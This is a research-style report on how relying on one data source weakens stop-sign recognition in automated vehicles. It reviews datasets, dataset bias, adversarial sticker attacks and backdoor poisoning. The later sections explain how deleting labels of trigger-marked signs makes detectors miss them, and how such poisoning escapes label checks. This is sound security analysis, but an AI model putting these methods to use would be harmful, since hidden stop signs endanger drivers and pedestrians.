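# Single-source training data as a weakness in stop-sign recognition for automated vehicles

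## How a car learns to recognise a stop sign

Traffic sign recognition is vehicle software that finds road signs in camera images and works out what they mean. In many cars it shows the sign on the dashboard to help the driver. In more automated cars, the software also acts on the sign, for instance by braking. The feature is now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found clear evidence of camera-based sign recognition at thirteen.

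Carmakers increasingly build sign-recognition software from neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. People have to photograph and label those examples. A data source is any party or process that collects, labels or supplies training data and could corrupt its whole contribution at once. In single-source training, all the examples of a critical class, such as stop signs, come from one data source. The security concern is that someone who can tamper with that source, or obtain a copy of its data, could make the car miss stop signs.

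### From camera frame to driving decision

As a car approaches a stop sign, its forward camera sends each frame to an object detector. This model outputs boxes around objects in the image, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Older systems recognised signs in separate steps. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015), in *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs*, describe the typical sequence as normalising the colours, picking out regions to search, extracting colour and shape features, detecting signs, and classifying them. A neural detector combines most of these steps in one or two networks. One-stage detectors such as YOLO produce boxes and classes in a single pass and are fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object, then examine each one, which is slower but tends to be more accurate. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, in *The Mapillary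 Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, used a detector that finds any kind of sign without classifying it, followed by a small separate network that sorts each detection into one of 400 classes. They also tried having the detector do all the sorting itself, but it performed badly.

Whatever its design, a detector first produces a long list of candidate boxes, most of them with low scores. The detection software merges duplicates and deletes every box that scores below a fixed confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 (the numbers here are only illustrative). On a clear day the detector gives the stop sign 0.9, so the box survives and the driving software receives a stop sign and its position in the image. If a low sun, a branch or a sticker brings the score down to 0.3, the detection software deletes the box. The driving software then receives the same list it would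 on a road with no stop sign, so it has no doubtful detection to treat with caution.

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would let the detector accept this sign, but it would also accept every false box scoring between 0.25 and 0.5, and there are many of those on real streets. *Object Tracking and Geo-localization from Street Images* (2021), which introduced a US sign dataset, reports that detectors tend to mistake shop signs, billboards, hand-made yard-sale notices and licence plates for road signs. Braking for a billboard is dangerous too, so engineers have to choose a threshold that balances missed signs against false detections.

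One misread frame seldom decides whether a car recognises a sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, filmed German roads at 25 frames per second and got about 5 to 250 images of a sign each time they drove past one. Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund (2012), in *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance Systems*, observe that a real system can work well enough if it detects each sign just once. Many commercial cars retain a detected sign until they have passed it, a design this report calls sign memory. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from the car may therefore have to keep its detection score low for the whole approach. A map of known signs is another possible backstop, but it fails at road works, and Møgelmose and colleagues point out that somebody has to find the signs before they can go on the map.

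### Training on labelled boxes

A detector learns to produce its scores through supervised training. People draw a box around each sign in a large set of images and name its class. The training program runs the detector on an image, compares the output with the human labels, computes a penalty for the differences, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the penalty. It repeats this many thousands of times.

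How training treats everything outside the labelled boxes matters a great deal for security. In the standard set-up, a candidate region that does not overlap any labelled box counts as background, and its correct score is zero. If the detector gives a region the score *p* for "stop sign", the most common form of the penalty is −ln *p* when the region has a stop-sign label and −ln(1 − *p*) when it does not. Real detectors add further terms for the position of the box and the choice of class. When a detector gives 0.9 to a region that contains a stop sign, the penalty is about 0.11 if the annotator drew the box. If the annotator forgot, the penalty is about 2.30, some twenty times as large, and the next adjustment lowers the score for that kind of object, so an unlabelled stop sign trains the model to ignore stop signs.

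A detector needs examples of what to reject as well as what to recognise. Most of any street image is not a sign, and drawing boxes around all the sky, hedges and parked cars would be impractical, so the training program takes its examples of background from the areas annotators left unlabelled. Ertler and colleagues, for example, train their classification network on batches that mix 400 sign images with 100 pieces of background.

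Even datasets made in good faith are missing some labels. *Object Tracking and Geo-localization from Street Images* acknowledges that its data, like any dataset, may contain objects without annotations, and its annotators used their own judgement about signs that were turned away or half behind a tree. For the Mapillary dataset, Ertler and colleagues had 5,000 images containing 26,000 signs rechecked by a second annotator, who found 212 missed signs, a rate of 0.89%. Most of the missed signs were very small. An accidental omission among thousands of correct labels should lower the scores only a little. Deliberately omitting labels, however, is a form of data poisoning, which means altering training examples or labels so that the trained model misbehaves.

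### The public datasets

Carmakers do not publish their systems, so most research on attacks and defences relies on a few public datasets. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) comes from Ruhr University Bochum. The LISA dataset comes from the Laboratory for Intelligent and Safe Automobiles at UC San Diego, which released it in 2012 and added new recordings in 2014. Mapillary, a platform where the public uploads street-level photographs, published its Traffic Sign Dataset in 2019.

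| Dataset | Place | Size | Sign classes | Stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 51,840 cropped images | 43 | share of the total shown in a chart |
| LISA, original | Southern California | 7,855 labelled signs in 6,610 frames | 47 | 1,821 |
| LISA, extension | San Diego area | 6,094 labelled signs in 5,638 frames | 35 | 2,332 |
| Mapillary | worldwide | 257,541 labelled signs in 52,453 images, plus 53,377 partly labelled images | 400 | no total in its paper |

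Two other datasets come up repeatedly. The University of Vermont's *Automotive Repository of Traffic Signs* (ARTS) contains manually labelled US signs in three configurations: easy, challenging and video logs. COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories, including "stop sign". It was not made for driving, but many ready-made detectors come with weights already trained on it, so a researcher can download a working stop-sign detector without collecting any images.

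Nearly a quarter of LISA's original labels are stop signs, while the 55 mph speed limit has only two examples. However, LISA's annotators labelled frames from video, so one physical stop sign can be counted many times. GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign, so its 51,840 images show only a little over 1,700 signs. Stallkamp and colleagues set the limit of 30 partly because cars pass stop signs slowly, and without a limit the dataset would contain many nearly identical pictures of them.

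GTSRB also differs from the others in what it can train. Each image contains one sign with a narrow margin around it, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page. Such images suit classification, where the program is given a sign and must name it. Training a detector requires whole scenes, as Møgelmose and colleagues noted in 2012. An attack experiment on GTSRB can therefore show a model mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but it cannot show a detector failing to find the stop sign in a street.

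### Three meanings of "single source"

"Single source" can mean that a model's training data came from one place, one supplier or one public copy, and each is a different weakness.

Training data from one place or one set of conditions leaves gaps in a model's examples, even without an attacker. Stallkamp and colleagues built GTSRB from about ten hours of daytime driving in Germany, in three months of 2010, with one model of camera. The LISA extension comes from a single car with a fixed camera in dry San Diego weather, and Møgelmose and colleagues advise anyone interested in bad weather to use other data. A model trained only on that extension has no examples of a stop sign in snow.

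A dataset can depend on one supplier even when its coverage is excellent. The Mapillary images show almost every inhabited part of the world, and Mapillary (2019) advertised their range of sensors, focal lengths and viewpoints. Ertler and colleagues count more than 200 camera manufacturers. Yet Mapillary's own software drew the first set of boxes on every fully labelled image, and one team of 15 annotators, working to one specification, corrected them. At least two annotators looked at each sign, which protects reasonably well against one person's carelessness but less well against a fault in the shared software or instructions, which would affect images from every continent in the dataset.

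If a developer relies on one public dataset, an attacker can get the same data. GTSRB is free to download, and UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* is available under an academic licence. An attacker can use either to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for one they cannot inspect, and practise attacks on it.

Tesla is an example of how training data can be single-source in some of these senses but not others. Roboflow (2020), a company that sells computer-vision tools, summarised a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, on unusual stop signs, including signs behind foliage, in odd mountings, on school buses and swinging gates, and with small print that exempts some drivers. According to Roboflow, Tesla gathers such cases from its customers' cars, at a rate of millions of images a day. If this six-year-old, second-hand account from a vendor is roughly right, the data come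 from many places, but one company collects and labels them, and they are closed to outsiders.

Using several datasets does not alone remove these dependences. A developer who combines the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset with Mapillary Vistas, an earlier street-scene dataset, still relies on one supplier. The same contractor may have labelled two carmakers' datasets from different continents. Overlap is even harder to detect in merged collections. TS-1M, the dataset in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), draws its images from earlier academic datasets, public platforms and other internet sources, so a developer who adds it to one of those earlier datasets may include the same images twice.

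Pretrained weights are even easier to overlook. Developers usually start with a network already trained on a large general collection of images, often ImageNet, and adjust it. Ertler and colleagues did this when they trained one detector on a Chinese sign dataset and another on Mapillary Vistas, so both detectors started from the same weights even though their training images differed. The practice persists because it works. Starting from weights trained on Mapillary's signs instead raised the average precision on the Chinese data (a summary of how many signs a detector finds and how few false alarms it raises) from 91.3 to 97.6. Anyone who tampered with the starting weights could affect every model built on them, although later training might weaken the effect.

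Merging datasets sometimes supplies a second source. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) combined LISA with GTSRB and pooled their stop-sign images because the American and German signs look the same. The resulting stop-sign class has images from two teams, two countries and several cameras. Signs used in only one of the two countries gained no second source. It therefore makes more sense to count the sources for each class, and the parties who handled the data, than to count the datasets.

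### Two points of attack

*Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong, 2025) makes the usual distinction between two kinds of attack: data poisoning, which corrupts the training set, and evasion, which alters the input to a finished model. For stop signs, the most important evasion attack is the hiding attack, a physical change to the sign that stops an unaltered model from detecting it.

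The poisoner needs to be able to change the training data. Someone who uploads photographs to an open platform controls only the pixels, a member of a labelling team controls only the boxes and class names, and someone who hosts a dataset or a copy of it may control both. Hapuarachchi and colleagues note that developers need so much data that they may collect it from both trusted and untrusted sources, including the internet. Poisoning the data doesn't require going near a road, but if it plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present, someone must later put that cue on or near a real sign.

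An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from a car needs physical access to the sign and a model on which to design the change, but no access to the carmaker or its suppliers. Commercial systems are closed, so Wang and colleagues assume the most realistic case, in which the attacker designs a sticker on publicly available models and hopes that it also works on the car. A public dataset helps this attacker because anyone can read it, and nobody has to alter it.

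Secrecy therefore helps more against an attacker who hides a sign than against one who poisons the training data. If a carmaker keeps its training images private, the first attacker loses the exact copy but still has the sign and public models trained on similar data. Secrecy does not stop a labelling contractor, who already has the images, from poisoning them. Poisoning can also affect more cars, because poison that survives training goes into every car that runs the model, while a sticker affects only the cars that pass one sign.

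## What a model learns from one dataset and what wider data changes

A sticker can keep a car's model from recognizing a stop sign that drivers still read easily, so the model must rely partly on cues that drivers don't use. Those cues depend a good deal on the training data.

### How a model comes to rely on the wrong cue

Training reinforces any pattern that reduces the model's error on the training data, whether or not it has anything to do with stop signs. If every stop sign in a dataset stands at a suburban junction in dry weather, the appearance of a dry suburban junction helps the model predict stop signs. The colour balance of a particular type of camera, midday light or one country's sign design can also help. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut when it predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

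Suppose a very small model uses only two cues. The shape cue is +1 for a red octagon and −1 for anything else. The setting cue is +1 for a dry suburban junction and −1 for anywhere else. The model multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total *t* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). Suppose also that the two cues always agree in the training data, because every image of a stop sign shows a dry suburban junction and no other image does. Any two weights that add up to 4, such as 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 1 and 3, then give the same scores on every training image, 0.98 for a stop sign and 0.02 for everything else. The training penalty is therefore the same for all of them.

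The choice of weights matters when the car encounters a stop sign in snow, where the shape cue is +1 and the setting cue is −1. With a weight of 4 on shape and 0 on setting, the model's confidence is still 0.98. With weights of 2 and 2 it is 0.50, and with 1 and 3 it is 0.12, which most confidence thresholds would reject. Training determined the output for only two of the four combinations of cues. A real image has far more than two cues, so vastly more combinations are missing from the training images. Some of them lie very close to an ordinary picture of a stop sign, and attackers look for these.

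A second data source can close some of these gaps. If half the stop signs in the new data stand in snow, the weights 2 and 2 have a penalty of 0.69 on each of those images, against 0.02 for the weights 4 and 0, so training shifts the weight towards shape. But if the new source also contains only images of dry junctions, the penalty for each choice of weights stays the same, however many images are added. Extra data corrects the model's reliance on a cue only if it includes images where the cue doesn't predict the answer.

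### Dataset bias since 2011

The computer-vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros made this problem well known in 2011. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) describes their test. They chose cars and people, which appear in many datasets, trained a model on one dataset, and compared its results on that dataset's test images with its results on the others. Performance dropped sharply on the other datasets. They found this odd, because all the datasets were supposed to represent the same visual world, and concluded that some popular ones were so biased that researchers should have retired them long before.

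*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) repeated the test with cars and cows, comparing features from a deep network with an older, hand-designed way of describing images. The deep features did well within each dataset, but the gap between datasets was almost as large as with the older method. For some classes, deep features might even make the bias worse, because they capture more of the detail specific to one collection. The paper also found that bias in the negative examples, the images without the object, persisted whichever features it used. Sign detectors take their background examples from the same photographs as their signs, so a single source affects both what the model accepts as a stop sign and what it rejects.

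Larger datasets have not removed the gap either. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports the same comparison for modern collections of web images. A network trained on one collection, YFCC, had a loss (an error measure, lower being better) of 1.76 on held-out YFCC images and between 2.03 and 2.76 on five other collections. A network trained on another, CC, also had a loss of 1.76 on held-out images from its own collection, but only between 1.87 and 2.01 on the others. The task was self-supervised, meaning it used no labels, so these losses don't translate into missed objects. They suggest that some datasets prepare a model for unfamiliar images much better than others, and the paper proposes combining datasets as a simple remedy.

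### What sign models lose on unfamiliar data

Road signs vary by country, so researchers typically collect sign datasets one country at a time, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). The stop sign is among the more uniform designs, but Zhao, Ma and colleagues show in *TSCLIP* (2024) that China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia have stop signs worded in the local language.

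Zhao and colleagues took 46 common sign types from ten public datasets, trained classifiers on two datasets at a time so that the training data covered every sign type, and tested them on the other eight. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, averaged 51.9% accuracy after training on Chinese and Slovenian signs and 65.2% after training on Russian and American ones. The model trained on Chinese and Slovenian signs classified only 21.2% of the American signs correctly.

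Zhao and colleagues give no score for the datasets the models trained on, so their results don't directly show how far scores fell on other data. The German GTSRB data allow a rough comparison. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, trained eight networks on GTSRB, all of which scored between 96% and 99.4% on its test images. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, ResNet50 scored 60.0% on German signs after training on the Chinese and Slovenian data and 65.4% after training on the Russian and American data. The two studies used different networks and lists of sign types, but the gap of more than 30 points is too large for those differences to explain fully.

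Much broader training data shrinks the gap. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, the March 2026 paper behind the merged dataset TS-1M, removed one dataset at a time from the training data, together with all other images from the same region, and then tested on the removed dataset. ResNet50 averaged 89.0% across ten such tests, ranging from 84.6% on Polish signs to 95.1% on Belgian ones. It scored 94.9% on the German data and 90.7% on the American data. When trained on all the datasets and tested on TS-1M's own test images, it averaged 92.6%. Because the two averages come from different test images, the 3.6-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much accuracy drops in an unfamiliar region.

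The removal also depends on knowing where every image came from. If one of the public collections merged into TS-1M contained German images that weren't identified as German, some would have stayed in the training data for the German test.

All these figures are for naming a sign in a cropped picture, averaged over many sign types. Finding a sign in a street scene is a different task, and the most recent result for it is commercial. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a system using a camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR) missed 0.49% of signs over 221,068 test sequences, on a Qualcomm dataset from more than 60 countries. It also reports that the result was stable across lighting, road type and weather. The laser scanner, which measures depth and reflectivity, contributed to this, so the breadth of the data doesn't fully explain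 the result.

Country is also too coarse a unit for measuring how varied a dataset is. *ROADWork* (2024), a study of road works, found that object detectors lose accuracy when moved from one city to another in the same country, especially on rare objects.

### More images or more variety

ResNet50's accuracy on American signs was 21.2% in the test by Zhao and colleagues and 90.7% in the TS-1M test. The second model was trained on many times more images from more sources, and it used a different list of sign types, so any of these differences could have helped.

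The results in *TSCLIP* partly isolate the effect of data quantity. The Russian and American datasets together hold about 71,500 images, four times as many as the Chinese and Slovenian ones, and the model trained on the larger pair has a published average 13 points higher. But the two averages cover different test sets, because each model skipped the datasets it had trained on. On the six datasets used to test both models, the simple average is 57.5% for the smaller pair and 59.6% for the larger. The model with four times the data did worse on Iranian, Indian and Belgian signs. This comparison covers only one network and two pairs of datasets, but it offers little evidence that quantity alone is enough.

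Image counts can also overstate the variety in a dataset. TS-1M's total of 1.27 million images includes rotated, recoloured or blurred copies of existing images, which enlarged the set by about 30%.

Quantity matters where examples are scarce. ResNet50's accuracy fell to 83.8% on the sign types with the fewest images in TS-1M. Stop signs are common in most datasets, so a developer who already has thousands of stop-sign images will probably gain more from images taken in new conditions than from more images taken in the same conditions.

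Variety can also come from the data used to pretrain a model. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, which OpenAI had pretrained on a very large collection of captioned images, on the same Chinese and Slovenian signs. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 72.3% on the unfamiliar datasets, 20 points above ResNet50. Mixing some of CLIP's original weights back in after each round of training raised this to 77.0%. CLIP differs from ResNet50 in more than its pretraining, but the result is consistent with the idea that varied pretraining helps a model recognize unfamiliar signs. A developer with a single source of stop signs may therefore have a broader model than one would expect from the sign data alone.

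### The fragile-features argument

An attacker poses a different problem from the natural variation a model meets in an unfamiliar country. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often very slightly, to make a model fail. Many researchers had regarded them as flukes caused by too little data or by the geometry of very large input spaces. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they come from real patterns in the data that predict the right answer well but break under tiny changes.

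A feature *f* is any number computed from an image *x*. Let the label *y* be +1 for a stop sign and −1 for anything else. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) over the data is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right answer. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed every image, within a set limit, to make *y* · *f*(*x*) as low as possible. A fragile feature (the paper's word is "non-robust") is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards usefulness but not robustness, so a model will learn fragile features along with the rest.

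To test whether fragile features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from altered images. They took an image of a dog, for example, changed it imperceptibly until an ordinary model classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the whole dataset looks wrongly labelled. They trained a new model on only these images and tested it on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that the visible content of each picture consistently matched a wrong label. The model still scored 43.7%. The imperceptible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

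In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from a model that had learned to resist attacks by training on attacked images, and they rebuilt the dataset to keep only the features that model used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a model with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. So changing the data alone can make a model harder to fool. But this method removed information from the dataset and needed an attack-resistant model to identify what to remove, whereas adding a second supplier's photographs removes nothing.

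The paper also works out a simple mathematical case that bears on the kind of variety a developer should look for. Two classes of points form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, and a penalty, *C*, limits how far an attacker moves a point. The model's extra loss under attack is the sum of (*Cv* / (*Cv* − 1))² − 1 over the directions in which the points vary, where *v* is the variance in each direction. With *C* = 2 and two directions that each have variance 2, the extra loss is 1.56. If the variances are 3 and 1, the total variance is the same, but the extra loss rises to 3.44. The narrow direction contributes 3 of that, because a small shift there has a large effect on the model's prediction.

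New data that double the variance in the narrow direction, from 1 to 2, cut the extra loss from 3.44 to 1.22. Doubling the variance in the wide direction, from 3 to 6, cuts it only to 3.19. Collecting more points with the same spread doesn't change it. Real images don't form two tidy clouds, and wider clouds overlap more, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Still, if the formula is any guide, a second source of stop signs helps against attacks when it varies something that the first source held almost constant, and doubling the number of images from the first source would not help.

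### Replies to the argument

Some critics accept the experiments but dispute how much they explain. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use fragile features. These examples don't fool other models, and a model can't learn anything general from them. Gabriel Goh found that ordinary, visible features that had leaked into the strangely labelled dataset could account for a small part of the accuracy. Goh also pointed out that the definitions would count a mixture of a robust feature and useless noise as fragile. Ilyas and colleagues answered that a model trained on such mixtures would have failed on the normal test images, and theirs did not.

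*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that fragile features are less useful than ordinary ones, because a model cannot learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone.

The latest of these replies, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), divides adversarial examples into two groups. Some exploit fragile features in the data. Others, which it calls adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for the second group in 2019, claiming only that fragile features are enough to cause adversarial examples. I see no real conflict between the two papers on this point, but the relative size of the groups matters a great deal to a carmaker. An attack that exploits a fragile feature should work on many models trained on similar data, so an attacker with a copy of the dataset gains a lot. An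 attack on a blind spot in one network's weights should mostly fail on a separately trained network, even one trained on the same data.

Neither group gives much reason to expect that wider data will stop a determined attacker. Wider data weakens cues that work only in one place, but a fragile feature may well predict stop signs in every country, and training on data from every country will then reinforce it. If the weakness lies in the weights, new data will move the blind spots without necessarily removing them.

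### The same networks on two datasets

Pavlitska and colleagues tested this directly by training the same networks on LISA and on GTSRB and then attacking each one. They used all of GTSRB but only the 16 most common sign types from LISA, 6,834 images in all, and shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. They designed the changes to the sign with full access to the network under attack, making an inconspicuous version that resembles dirt or graffiti and a more obvious one.

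In the physical test, a camera moved towards printed copies of the altered stop signs pinned to a white wall. The attack success rate here is the share of altered images that the network put in the wrong class the attacker had chosen.

| Network | Size (parameters) | LISA, inconspicuous | LISA, visible | GTSRB, inconspicuous | GTSRB, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 0.7 million | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
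| GTSRB-CNN | 16.6 million | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0.9 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first two networks were far easier to fool after training on LISA. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* tentatively attributes this to LISA's smaller size. The third network, which straightens the sign before classifying it, was harder to fool with visible changes after training on LISA.

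GTSRB has more images and more sign types than LISA, but it is hardly broader, because its images come from one country and one model of camera. The experiment therefore varies the number of images and the list of classes but barely changes diversity, so the first two rows don't show that broader data resists attack.

The success rate is also flawed because it counts an attack as failed whenever the network gives any answer other than the one the attacker chose, even if that answer is also wrong. Pavlitska and colleagues note that the GTSRB-trained networks tended to misclassify even unaltered signs. On an unaltered stop sign, the LISA-trained networks gave their predicted class 78% to 93% confidence, while the GTSRB-trained ones gave theirs 8% to 87%. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore be ordinary misclassification, such as taking a stop sign for a no-entry sign.

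The third network's 0% results need the same caution. In the computer test, the LISA-trained version misread the visibly altered stop sign with 99.99% confidence. But the change was so faint that it may have been lost in printing, so the 0% results probably reflect the printer and camera more than the training data.

A cleaner experiment would keep the network, the number of stop-sign images and the list of classes fixed, and vary only the number of image sources. It would measure how often the network misses or misreads the sign, whatever it outputs instead. On present evidence, I expect wider data to substantially reduce errors on natural variation. I expect it to reduce vulnerability to adversarial attacks somewhat at best, but I am much less confident about that.

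### How much of the weakness came from the early networks

Researchers first demonstrated sticker attacks on stop signs using LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and Pavlitska and colleagues found that even recent work still relied on these two networks. In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues had already complained that nobody had tested such attacks on several network designs under standard conditions. In most early work, each network was trained only on its own dataset, so a reader couldn't tell whether the data or the design made it vulnerable.

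Network size does not explain the results. LISA-CNN is the smallest network in the comparison, but GTSRB-CNN is the largest, with more parameters than ResNet18.

Pavlitska and colleagues also tested five general-purpose designs, and two of them, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both kinds of change in the computer tests. On the LISA data, LISA-CNN and MobileNetV2 both classified 99.71% of clean test images correctly. After the inconspicuous attack, LISA-CNN assigned the stop sign to the attacker's class with 95% confidence, while MobileNetV2 still recognised a stop sign with 86% confidence. The data and the clean accuracy were the same, so the difference must come from the design or from how well the attack method suited it.

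Not all general-purpose designs were resistant, since ResNet18 and EfficientNet both failed. The printed-sign test covered only the three established sign networks, so the evidence for the more resistant designs comes entirely from digital images of two signs.

Network design and training data both seem to have affected the early results. When the networks were trained on LISA, the inconspicuous attack succeeded 100% of the time against LISA-CNN and 52% against GTSRB-CNN. When LISA-CNN was trained on GTSRB instead, the attack succeeded less than 2% of the time, though there are doubts about that measure. The early experiments on LISA-CNN thus combined the most easily fooled network with the dataset that left networks easiest to fool, so their success rates are a poor guide to how a modern detector trained on one source would behave.

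## Poisoned training data that makes stop signs disappear

Training reinforces any cue that predicts the labels, so an attacker who can change both the images and the labels can add a cue and choose how the detector responds to it. This creates a backdoor, and researchers call the cue the trigger. In a disappearance backdoor, the detector outputs no box for an object that shows the trigger.

To hide stop signs this way, an attacker adds the trigger to some of the stop signs in the training images and deletes those signs' labels, so that the model learns to treat the marked signs as background. After the carmaker installs the model in its cars, someone places the trigger on a real sign. If the backdoor works, cars running the model miss that sign but still detect other stop signs.

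### How deleted labels create a hidden rule

The small model from the previous section, with all its weight on the sign's shape, illustrates the mechanism. Its total *t* is 4 for a red octagon, so an ordinary stop sign scores 0.98. Suppose the model also has an input that equals 1 when the trigger is on the sign and 0 when it isn't, with a weight of −8. For a marked stop sign, *t* is 4 − 8 = −4 and the score falls to 0.02, while an unmarked one still scores 0.98. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so the models with and without the extra input get identical results on them, however many images the tester uses.

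Training moves towards a weight of −8 on the trigger because it lowers the penalty. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 stop signs in the training data carry the trigger and have lost their labels. A model that doesn't use the trigger has to give all 1,000 signs the same score. The best single score is 0.80, which gives an average penalty of 0.50 per sign. With the weight of −8, the average penalty is 0.02.

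If careless annotators had instead missed 200 stop signs at random, nothing in the images would distinguish the labelled signs from the unlabelled ones. Scores for all of them would settle near 0.80, still above a threshold of 0.5. When the attacker leaves only signs with the trigger unlabelled, the whole drop in score falls on those signs.

Real detectors are harder to poison than this. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that marked objects without labels count as background, and each image has so many background regions that these objects add little to the total penalty. Relabelling an object as something else is easier, because the object stays among the few regions that training treats as objects.

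### Why a rare class is exposed

Stop signs make up a small part of most driving data. If 1,000 of 100,000 street images each contain one stop sign, altering 200 of those 1,000 changes 0.2% of the images but 20% of the stop signs. Researchers usually state poisoning rates as a share of all images or of all eligible objects, so a rate that sounds negligible can mean that much of one class is poisoned. If all the stop signs come from one data source, an attacker inside that source can alter them without touching the other 99,000 images.

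Because the altered images have no "stop sign" label, a developer who checks every image with that label sees 800 correct labels and none of the altered images. A random sample of 500 images would contain one altered image on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

*ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) argues that a quick scan of a dataset reveals missing boxes. That is plausible for a small dataset, but in a large one, deliberate omissions are mixed with accidental ones. If annotators missed signs as rarely as Mapillary's did, 100,000 images with about five signs each would still contain roughly 4,600 accidental omissions, compared with the attacker's 200. Sorting the missed signs by size might still expose the attacker's, because most of the signs Mapillary's annotators missed were very small and a trigger has to be large enough to see.

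### From BadNets to BadDet

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoor attacks in 2017 with *BadNets*, a paper about weaknesses in the machine-learning supply chain. As Dunnett and colleagues describe it, the attacker stamps a trigger on some training images and relabels them as a target class. The trained model classifies ordinary images normally but assigns the target class to anything that carries the trigger. The attack targeted classifiers, which always output some class, so it could only make them mistake one class for another.

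Poisoned training data can also make a detector miss an object entirely. In *BadDet* (2022), Chan and colleagues defined four backdoor attacks on detectors: making a false object appear, misclassifying one object, misclassifying every object in the image, and making an object disappear. To make objects disappear, they deleted the labels of marked objects from the training data. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) credits the four attacks to Gu's group, but Dunnett's and Shahzad's groups both trace them to *BadDet*.

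In 2023, Luo and colleagues extended the idea from hiding one chosen class to hiding any object marked with the trigger, by shrinking the labelled boxes to zero size. The same year, Cheng and colleagues taught the detector to associate the trigger with empty background by changing only the images, so checking labels against objects would not reveal the poisoning.

Dunnett and colleagues found that some of these attacks had looked stronger than they were. Luo's group had put the trigger on every object in the test images and measured the fall in mean average precision (mAP), the mean of the average precision for each class. Duplicate and misplaced boxes also lower mAP, so a low score can overstate how many objects vanished. On Faster R-CNN, mAP fell to 3.75 out of 100, but Dunnett and colleagues found that the detector had stopped finding 44% of the marked objects. On FCOS, a one-stage detector,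 mAP was 4.89 and the detector had stopped finding 29%.

Cheng's group used a trigger of the same fixed size in training and testing, and at that size their attack hid 62% of marked objects from Faster R-CNN. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger with the object, as a real sticker's apparent size would change with distance, the attack hid 38%.

### What control of training adds

*BadDet+* assumes a stronger attacker, who controls the training procedure as well as the data. The attack adds a penalty for every confident, correctly placed detection of a marked object. This penalty resembles the ordinary one for mistaking background for an object, but the training program counts it separately, so the large amount of ordinary background cannot outweigh it.

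Dunnett and colleagues compared their method with the older attacks on COCO, using FCOS, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based detector DINO. They marked one object at a time and counted the attack as successful if the detector no longer detected that object as its original class.

| Attack on COCO | What the attacker controls | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng's group, original | images | 33% | 38% | 32% |
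| Cheng's group, varied trigger sizes | images | 55% | 62% | 80% |
| Luo's group, original | images and labels | 29% | 44% | 98% |
| Luo's group, labels deleted outright | images and labels | 35% | 40% | 97% |
| BadDet+ | data and training | 97% | 98% | 98% |

The attacks that changed only the data hid between 29% and 62% of marked objects on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, while both versions of Luo's attack reached 97% or more on DINO. Poisoning a larger share of the data did not close the gap on FCOS and Faster R-CNN without badly damaging ordinary accuracy.

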